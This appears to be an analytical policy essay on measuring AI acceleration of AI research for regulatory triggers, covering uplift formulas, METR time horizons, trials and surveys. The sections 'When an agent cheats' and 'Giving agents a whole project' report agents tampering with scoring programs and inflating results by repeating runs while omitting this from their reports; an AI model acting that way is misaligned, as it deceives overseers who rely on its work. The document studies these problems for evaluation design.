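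Much of this disagreement is about whether labour can make up for scarce computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that computing power for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, and so hold progress back. Suppose σ between the two were 0.5, with the same weights as in Greenblatt's formula. An uplift of 2.83 would then speed up R&D only 1.55 times, and doubling the speed of R&D would take an elevenfold uplift. Labour alone could never speed up R&D more than 2.2 times, so a trigger set at 2.5 would never be met without more chips, however good the agents became.

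Such a strict limit seems implausible over a large range. If an AI company had today's staff but only one person with an abacus to do its computing, the strict formula would imply that giving the staff modern chips would make progress only about twice as fast, which is absurd. A low σ might still hold over a year or two, when a company has no time to invent ways of learning more from smaller experiments.

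The chips that run coding agents cannot run experiments at the same time, so a large gain in labour could leave less computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have started very small.

Kwa estimates that computing power is currently tripling every year, which by itself multiplies annual research input by about 1.6. If a company had eight times as much computing power two years from now and a researcher uplift of 3.52, its R&D would move about five times as fast as it does now, with AI accounting for a doubling. A trigger set at a doubling due to AI alone would therefore go off when the overall pace had already risen fivefold, and a government worried about having too little time would care about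 the overall pace.

### What "twice" means at each level

The formulas can convert a trigger set at a twofold speedup on one level into the equivalent trigger on another. The table uses Greenblatt's exponents, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and holds computing power constant.

| What AI has to double | Researcher uplift needed | Rise in code output needed | Met at eight times the code? |
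|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | 1.4 | 2-fold | Yes |
| Researcher uplift | 2 | 4-fold | Yes, at 2.83 |
| Pace of R&D | 3.5 | about 12-fold | No, at 1.77 |
| Overall AI progress, including larger training runs | 5.3 | about 28-fold | No, at about 1.5 |

On Anthropic's quarterly figures, a trigger for doubled code output would have gone off by the end of 2025, and one for doubled researcher uplift in early 2026. A trigger for doubled R&D speed would still not have gone off by mid-2026. Kwa thought then that R&D speed could reach double within the next year or so, and METR's November assessment suggests it may have taken only a few months.

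A government might use a lower level as advance notice of a higher one, for example by setting a researcher uplift trigger at 2.5 to warn of a doubling in the pace of R&D. With Greenblatt's central exponents, the doubling comes at an uplift of 3.5, so the warning would come somewhat earlier. With a labour exponent of 0.7, the doubling comes at 2.7, and the warning would arrive at almost the same time. With an exponent of 0.3, it comes at 10, and the warning would look like a false alarm for a long while. Nobody yet knows which exponent is right, so an early trigger like this should carry only a light obligation, such as a report.

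### More engineers, or faster ones

Greenblatt's formula takes serial uplift as its input. Many estimates start from parallel uplift, the number of extra engineers that AI is worth, so they must first be converted to serial uplift.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) splits coding into many tasks, allocates people and agents among them, and treats their combined output as that of a larger team. It then takes the square root of the increase in team size to get the increase in speed, so a team four times as large counts as working twice as fast. The model combines this serial coding labour with computing power to calculate how many experiments the company can run, using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function for that step as well.

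The square root roughly accounts for work that has to happen in order. Better tools could let more of that work happen in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers improving a robot factory, who could test many changes at once if they had an accurate enough simulator of the production line.

The conversion can decide whether a trigger goes off. The project's median estimate for the start of 2026 was that AI was as useful as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The square root of 1.8 is about 1.3, so a trigger set at 1.5 would have gone off if it measured the parallel speedup but not if it measured the serial one. Another forecaster prefers an exponent between 0.1 and 0.3 to the square root's 0.5. With an exponent of 0.2, a hundred times as many engineers would get the work done only about 2.5 times as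 fast.

The square-root rule also matters for the superhuman coder. Having 30 times as many agents as engineers increases speed about 5.5-fold, while having each agent work 30 times faster gives the full 30-fold gain.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began using coding uplift to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. In its simplest method, the project assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. It subtracts one because an uplift of one means that AI gives no help. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put coding uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20.

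With these numbers, uplift would reach 5 after ten months and 20 about eleven months after that. A coding uplift trigger set at 5 would therefore give nearly a year's notice of the automated coder. This notice is the most useful thing the method offers a government, but the method's inputs are uncertain. Kokotajlo based them partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff and partly on colleagues' judgement, and in the project's full model the uplift of an automated coder is 32 instead of 20.

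### Do the milestones leave out the bottlenecks?

*AI 2027* paired each milestone with a speed-up of AI progress: 5 times for the superhuman coder, 25 times for a superhuman AI researcher, and 250 and 2,000 times for the next two stages. One critic used Amdahl's law to argue that such numbers were impossible. Suppose AI R&D consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI becomes far better than people at 190 of them but hardly better at the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

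Defenders of the scenario replied that an AI barely better than people at ten important activities would not have reached the milestone, because a superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job of the best human researcher, including any part that would otherwise hold up the work. It also runs about 30 times as fast as a person, so it finishes those ten activities 30 times sooner even if its work on them is no better than a human's. Any remaining limit has to be something like a shortage of chips.

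The critic largely accepted this but objected to the dates instead, arguing that if the milestone includes every bottleneck, companies will take much longer to reach it than *AI 2027* supposed. The critic also suspected that building a better model involves many kinds of work beyond what people usually mean by AI research, and that the forecasters had not allowed enough time for AI to master them. Later events partly support each side. In its 2025 model, the AI Futures Project forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than it previously had, largely because it expected less acceleration before that point. METR, by contrast, found no sign of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next twelve months, although Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's warning that its understanding had changed several times.

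The reply works less well for the superhuman coder, because people may still be choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. If that work took half of their time and nothing could replace it, even instant coding would at most double the pace of research, well short of the fivefold speed-up in *AI 2027*. A fivefold speed-up would require automated coding to save a good deal of the other work or of the computing power, perhaps by catching bugs before an experiment wastes a week of chip time. If a government learned that agents had taken over all of a company's coding, it would still have to find out how much the remaining work was slowing the company's research.

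## How is coding without human help measured, and what do the results show?

An examiner can check whether agents can do a company's coding alone by setting them test tasks or by looking at what happens when researchers give them real work. In 2026, agents appeared far more independent in test scores than in records of real work.

The best-known test score is METR's time horizon, which states an agent's ability in hours of human work.

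### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR uses a large collection of software tasks that take a person anywhere from seconds to a working day or more. Each task has a clear goal and a result that a computer can check. METR times skilled programmers on the tasks, then measures how often an agent working without help succeeds at each one.

Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% success towards zero as the tasks get longer. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains that the time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes the much shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

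The curve is easiest to follow as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (50% horizon / task length)^k

The exponent k describes how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which corresponds to a k of 1. Its odds of success on a four-hour task are 16/4, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance.

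A drafter who required more reliability would get a much shorter horizon. On this curve, the horizon is about 50 minutes at 95% success and about ten minutes at 99%. Both figures are extrapolated from the shape of the curve, but they illustrate the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50% standard does not address reliable performance at all.

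The success rate that a replacement trigger should require depends on whether a computer can check that the agent's code works. If it can, a company can run the agent three times and keep whichever attempt passes. With a 50% success rate and independent attempts, at least one will pass 87.5% of the time. If it can't, an engineer has to read all three attempts to find a good one. The agent then still needs human help, so 80% is a better starting point than 50%.

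An agent's time horizon depends on whom METR timed, because slower programmers make every task look longer and so lengthen the horizon. Witkin argues that METR's sample of people was too small and was biased towards its staff's peers.

### Why the method suits a trigger

An examiner needs only the model, the tasks and a sandbox (a closed computing environment that keeps the agent from doing harm outside it). The examiner can therefore run the test before the company releases the model, without asking employees how much they think it helps them. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning.

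Other people can repeat the test too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data. The current version of the test runs on Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute, so a government body has already built part of what a state examiner would need.

In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which gave a check on how stable its scores were. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. It left out another 19 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A government that wanted to compare new models with old ones would have to require companies to keep the old ones.

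Outside testers may not be free to report their findings independently. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. METR has to negotiate for the right to publish without permission, whereas a law could give that right to a state examiner.

### Running out of long tasks

METR can measure an agent's horizon only if the agent fails some of METR's tasks. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Those tasks were hard enough to measure GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

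METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the estimate is noisy because METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and has more often had to guess how long the long ones would take people. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, but still concluded that her forecasts from a few weeks earlier had been much too cautious.

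With an interval that wide, a trigger set at 24 hours would not have fired on the central estimate, but the true value could easily have been above 24. A drafter has to choose between the central estimate, which risks missing a dangerous model, and the top of the interval, which would cause false alarms whenever the test was imprecise. The noise also makes it hard to judge how fast agents are improving. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as the previous leader, which had been released only two months earlier. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical accident.

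More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would alone require 6,000 hours of skilled work, which would cost $900,000 at $150 an hour. The tasks might also be too easy for the next generation of models within a year.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, so the update extends the scale but still relies on the guesswork that Cotra described. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

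In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check a program or a proof but hard when nobody will know for months whether a research idea was good.

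These failures wouldn't stop a trigger that covers only coding from firing. But AI companies also need engineers to build evaluations, which takes judgement as well as coding, and an agent may write flawless code for a test that measures nothing interesting.

### When an agent cheats

An agent can sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the task, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file or tampering with the scoring program. Examiners must then decide how to treat that attempt.

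METR (2026) said in its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol that its measurement of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The three treatments gave horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A trigger set at one 40-hour working week would have fired under two of them.

How METR should score the cheating is not obvious. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure may underrate an agent that could have done the task honestly. For a replacement trigger, failure is the more natural choice, because a company cannot hand its engineering to a system that fakes results. A low score could still falsely reassure a government, since the company might train the cheating out of the next version and the measured horizon would jump with little change in underlying skill. A trigger should specify in advance how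 cheating is scored and require the examiner to publish the results under the alternatives.

The two higher values are also well beyond the range where METR has many tasks, so a score of 71 hours would be imprecise even for an agent that never cheated.

### What happens when agents do real work

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of agents' success inside an AI company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave estimates of how often agents completed researchers' tasks on their own:

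| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate for the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, but agents working alone still failed more often than they succeeded at tasks that would take a person a morning.

Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 35% at launching training runs, 29% at building the environments in which models are trained and tested, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A replacement trigger that requires agents to do all of a company's coding depends on the weakest of these categories, so an average of 46%, or even 80%, would be a poor measure of how close the trigger was to being met.

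*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported OpenAI's caution that the figures depend on more than the quality of the models, since researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 57% even though the agents' success rate on each type of task stays the same.

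The bias could equally make the agents' progress look slower than it was, because people tend to give a capable assistant harder jobs. An examiner could avoid this bias by reporting each category separately or by giving every new model the same sample of old tasks.

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used another AI agent to classify task outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended research is probably over-represented among the omitted tasks. The September figures also counted tasks in which a person had stepped in, so the success rates don't measure how often agents succeed on their own. In the previous six months, people had stepped in on over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November report separates out what agents did alone, which makes it much more useful for a replacement trigger.

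According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Do the benchmarks overstate independence?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used these company figures to argue that time-horizon charts are badly misleading about what agents can do now and how fast they are improving. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

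For comparison, Naam estimated the horizons METR's test would give, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. His estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's.

According to Naam, METR expected some of this gap because it was timing generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. An OpenAI researcher working on her own code is such an expert, so a task that takes her 16 minutes might count as more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only three to four times.

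Differences between test tasks and ordinary work could explain much of the rest. METR acknowledges in its paper on the method, which Witkin quotes, that its tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and seldom penalize a single mistake. Real tasks are often connected to other tasks, and people may disagree about whether they were done well. According to Infobae, METR gave a related warning in its November assessment of Anthropic, saying that the capabilities index behind the finding of doubled progress measures tasks that are easy to verify and may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. METR added that it could instead be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

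Naam's multiples are less certain than his general point. The benchmark side of the comparison is a prediction from another index, and an error of five points in that index would halve or double the gap. The company side includes researchers' vague instructions, and his adjustment for them is uncertain. Researchers may also interrupt an agent that would have succeeded.

Naam's claim about slow growth depends heavily on the 80% standard. A rough fit of METR's formula to the two rows of OpenAI's table, treating the bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon on real work of around 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, close to the four months reported for METR's original chart. On the same fit, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Those figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than the ones in the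 table, but they agree with Naam's finding that 80% horizons have grown slowly.

If this is right, OpenAI's agents have become much more likely to complete a hard task but only slightly more reliable on easy ones. They would be quickly nearing a trigger based on a 50% real-work horizon, but would have made little progress toward one based on an 80% horizon. Since replacement means that nobody is there to catch failures, the 80% horizon fits the definition better, though the 50% horizon gives earlier warning.

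### Giving agents a whole project

In short tasks, whether from METR or from OpenAI's records, a person still decides what needs doing. Some evaluators have therefore given agents an entire research project.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI described an evaluation called InnovationEval. They asked agents to invent a new method of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. They compared the results with a method from a recent human-written paper. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of time on a GPU, the kind of chip used for AI.

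Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and removed gains that came from breaking the spirit of the task, Sol's share fell to 15%. The remaining improvement seems to have come from copying methods already available to the model.

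Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from whichever happened to score well, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully. For a replacement trigger, this matters as much as the low score, because an agent whose reports need a full audit is not working without human help.

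The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, and GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, but it still fell short of the original. Owen and Bye took this as a sign that models still have difficulty carrying out ideas, as well as coming up with them. They also said that recent models do far better than those of a year ago, and that one test based on one paper can't show how agents would do in other areas of research.

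METR has tried a different measure, the **expenditure horizon**, which takes account of cost. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value than people below that budget and worse value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, but it considers this figure very uncertain.

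Six models then worked alone from a highly refined record, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. So the best agents could compete with people on small improvements, but people achieved more for the same money on larger budgets. A replacement trigger with a cost limit could use this measure directly, and another advantage of the measure is that it has no maximum score.

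## How is the effect on human engineers measured, and how far can the figures be trusted?

To measure how much AI multiplies an engineer's output, an examiner has to compare what she did with AI to what she would have done without it, which nobody can observe. If she fixes a bug in an hour with an agent's help, the examiner has to estimate how long it would have taken her by hand, using evidence such as another engineer's time, a similar bug or her own guess. The best methods make the comparison through a randomised trial, while the weakest make no comparison and just count how much code is produced.

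### Tossing a coin for each task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed bugs and missing features in open-source projects they already worked on. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether they could use AI for it. They worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their time, including any spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

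Because the developers defined each job before the coin toss, they could not inflate the measured benefit of AI by writing longer code or splitting one job into three. The same developers also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between them could not be mistaken for an effect of AI.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

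The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code, so they had a great deal of knowledge that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help in the same setting.

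The developers believed they had taken 20% less time, an uplift of 1.25, but they recorded taking 19% longer, an uplift of 0.84. They therefore overestimated their uplift by about half, even though they were judging their own recent work and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, it had concluded that the data were unreliable for estimating the effect of AI. The table shows its raw results converted to uplift factors, where a value below 1 means that AI slowed people down.

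| Developers | Change in time with AI | Uplift factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both intervals from the second trial include 1, so both results are consistent with AI having had no effect. METR still thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up by then and that the trial was missing much of the gain.

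The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR that they were withholding some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to have chance decide whether they could use AI.

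Leaving out even one such job can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine jobs that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 18.2 with AI, an uplift of 2.1. If she keeps the tenth out of the trial, the measured uplift falls to 1.1. A trial of this kind therefore underestimates uplift most on the jobs where AI helps most, which is a serious fault in an early warning.

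Task times also became unreliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose an engineer uses four agents to finish four tasks in two hours, and each task would have taken her two hours by hand. AI appears to have saved no time if she logs two hours for every task, but her uplift is four if she divides the two hours among them. Infobae reported that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once during peak use.

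A government could pay people more to work without AI, or order a company to have some of its staff do so for a week. But engineers who have spent a year directing agents would be out of practice, so comparing their work with and without AI would exaggerate the uplift.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

In METR's next design, everyone can use AI. For METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published on 30 November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose.) People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

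This design removes the main reason for refusing to take part, and participants cannot hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Running several agents also causes less confusion, since they all work on the same job. The drawback is that METR compared different people with each other. In the earlier trials, each developer worked both with and without AI. Here, a group that happened to include several fast engineers could make its model look better than it is. METR had warned in February that randomising people instead of tasks makes an effect harder to detect.

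The 1.8 is also relative to working with Opus 4.6, not to working by hand. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this job, the uplift over working by hand would be 2.7. A trigger based on this method would have to name an old model as its baseline, for example by requiring that engineers work three times as fast with the new model as with Opus 4.6. The company would have to keep Opus 4.6 running for as long as the law used it as the baseline.

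The alternative is to compare each model with the one before and multiply the results, as statisticians do with price indices. Errors multiply too, so if four comparisons in a row were each 20% too high, the final figure would be about double the true one.

Bravansky and Mahamud's result comes from a single task, speeding up a script. Agents do best at this kind of work because a computer can measure the result. The ratio could also depend on the cutoff the examiner chose. The first improvements to a slow script are usually easy and the later ones hard, so the two groups might have been closer after one hour than after eight. If both groups had reached the script's maximum speed early on, the better model's lead would have looked smaller than it was. METR publishes notes like Bravansky and Mahamud's with less review than its main research.

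The pilot timed active human work, which suits coding uplift. But a person who works half as long could still wait just as long for the result if her agents run unattended overnight. An agent might even reach the same result without help, in which case the person's hours would not be a useful measure. An official version of the trial should therefore also run each model alone on the same task and record both total time and human time.

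The measurement should also use many more tasks. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a standing set of 50, each taking a person with AI about an hour, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for each new model. Experts in AI research might cost ten times as much. Having two or three engineers try each task, as the post also suggests, would double or triple the cost. The comparison is weak because the proposal estimates how long the tasks would take without AI instead of timing people doing them.

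### Old tasks, new tasks and what the work is worth

Whoever chooses the tasks also influences the answer. METR (2026) distinguished three kinds of uplift in a note published in May: uplift on old tasks (the work people did before they had AI), uplift on new tasks (the work they do now) and uplift in value. It gave reasons to expect them to follow this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

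The researcher who used to code for half of her 40-hour week shows why. When her coding goes four times faster, her uplift on the old week's work is 1.6, but she won't keep doing the same work. Suppose she still codes for 20 hours and produces four times as much code. Doing the new week's work by hand would take 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of everything else, or 100 hours in all, so her uplift is 2.5. But she would never have chosen to write that much code by hand, so it is worth less to her than the hours it would have taken. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, her uplift in value is the square root of four, or 2.

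The three figures move apart as agents improve:

| Coding is faster by | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 16 times | 1.9 | 4 | 8.5 |

Measuring the speedup on a fixed list of jobs from before AI gives something close to the left-hand figure. Asking people how long last month's work would have taken without AI gives the right-hand figure. If coding were 16 times faster, a trigger set at 3 would go off under one method but not the other, even with perfect measurement. Neither method directly measures researcher uplift, which is the middle figure.

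### Asking the staff

Companies mostly measure uplift by asking their employees. The figures Anthropic has published have risen quickly. The document accompanying Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median self-reported uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users (Hjalmar Wijk discussed the document in a thread that the LessWrong user wunan highlighted in November 2025). The median was 4 in the March 2026 survey and around 12 in the informal polls that METR saw in the autumn.

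These numbers can't be reliably compared over time, because Anthropic asked different groups of people and may not have asked the same question. The choice of average can also matter within a single survey. For Opus 4.5, a trigger set at 2.5 would have gone off on the mean but not on the median, because a few people gave very high answers. Wijk suspected that the answers were inflated, but he also complained that Anthropic offered very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration. His complaint is fair, because doubts about a high figure do not show that the true figure is low.

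If Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift by as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, their median estimate would fall from 4 to about 2.7. That is close to the 2.8 that Kwa derived from the company's eightfold rise in merged code. The agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence. METR measured the error in sixteen people using tools that are now obsolete, and nobody knows whether people misjudge modern agents by the same amount.

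The answer of 12 could also be sincere but not measure the uplift in value. If employees were comparing their present work with doing it all by hand, a researcher who spends half her time coding would need to code 23 times faster to reach 12, and her uplift in value would be about 4.8.

METR tried to separate these meanings in its May survey of technical workers. It asked about speed, the difference in how long tasks take, and separately about value, defined as what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. METR's *Featured Research* reports a median gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times among 349 people, but warns that there are reasons to doubt even that. Most respondents did not work at a frontier AI company with access to unreleased models, so the survey cannot show that Anthropic's fourfold figure was wrong. It does show that people who use AI a great deal can report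 modest gains when asked about value.

### Asking what they would give up

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

This has an advantage over asking for a multiplier, because people weigh the agents against something whose usefulness they know. The answer also implies an uplift. If a team would accept losing four people out of ten to keep its agents, it rates six people with agents at least as highly as ten without, so having the agents is like having about 1.7 times as many people. The AI Futures Project's square-root rule converts this parallel gain into a serial uplift of about 1.3. The answer about computing power gives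 almost the same figure, since in Greenblatt's formula a labour uplift of 1.34 exactly offsets the loss of 30% of a company's computing power.

An uplift of 1.3 is less than half of Kwa's figure for Anthropic. Part of the difference may come from the conversions, which use exponents that their inventors regard as rough. People may also be reluctant to say they would part with colleagues, who supply ideas as well as code. If respondents assumed they could fall back on older agents, their answers measured only what the newest ones add. There is also an upward bias, because a team that has organised its work around agents would suffer badly for a few months without them. Its members would give up a lot to avoid that disruption, even if the agents had added little to begin with.

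In another poll at OpenAI, according to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. This comparison is very close to the wording of OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, so the poll is more relevant to that threshold than the tests in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The poll covered only 28 people, so even if OpenAI had picked them at random, the true share would probably lie between 82% and nearly 100%. If it picked enthusiasts, the share among all researchers could be much lower, and High refers to every researcher. Someone who finds the model slightly more useful than an engineer also gives the same answer as someone who finds it ten times more useful. A poll like this can therefore help to establish that a company has reached High, but it cannot measure progress beyond that point. The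 question about headcount would still be informative then, since the answer could rise from 40% to 60% or 80%.

All of these surveys would become less reliable if a law used their results. AI company employees often own shares in their employer, so they would have a reason to give low answers if high ones could trigger regulation. At present they may have a reason to give high answers, because high figures impress investors and recruits. A government comparing surveys from before and after such a law could therefore mistake the effect of these incentives for a change in uplift.

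### Counting what comes out

Counting code is much easier than measuring its value. The usual units are lines, commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (proposed changes that another developer normally checks before merging). Becker and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of working developers, which found that AI raised such counts by 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues objected that wordier code or smaller changes can raise these counts without making anyone more productive.

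Laboratory experiments avoid this by giving everyone the same task. Becker and colleagues cite two, which found speed-ups of 56% and 21%. But in the first, developers built a very basic web server in JavaScript. Few professional jobs are that simple, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. METR's fixed-task pilot uses a more realistic job, but a regulator should expect the same objection to any task an examiner makes up.

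Companies' software tools automatically record what happens after developers submit more code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes figures from Faros AI covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more than before, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output.

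Some of the work has moved from the author to the reviewer. Suppose a change used to take 15 hours to write and 1 to review, and now takes 10 to write and 4 to review. The author works 1.5 times as fast, but the team needs 14 hours instead of 16, so it is only about 1.14 times as fast. If fixing bugs adds more than two hours per change, the team is slower than before.

Automatic tests do not catch every problem in code. METR's *研究笔记*, the Chinese edition of its list of research notes, summarises a study in which project maintainers reviewed recent agents' code that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. A count of changes that pass tests could therefore be about twice the number that a careful team would accept.

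AI companies may be different, because their engineers write a lot of experimental code that they throw away after a week, and careless work matters less in such code than in a payment system. Anthropic counts code that its staff merge, which at least excludes changes that nobody accepted. But merging a change only shows that a reviewer let it through, and a reviewer with eight times as much to read may let more through. OpenAI acknowledged in September that AI research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments.

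### What a regulator could check

Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to show them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rested substantially on non-public evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access for testing and used five tasks. It looked at whether AI was dramatically accelerating the company's R&D, but did not try to verify whether Anthropic had met any particular threshold in its policies. A binding trigger would require someone to verify that. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

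Company records are the easiest evidence to audit, because an inspector can compare the reported figures for merged code, agent hours and spending with the company's own logs and bills. Infobae reported that the typical OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. A regulator with access could confirm both numbers, and so how much AI the staff used, but could not tell from them how much more research the staff did. Research output is very unlikely to have grown by 62% in a month.

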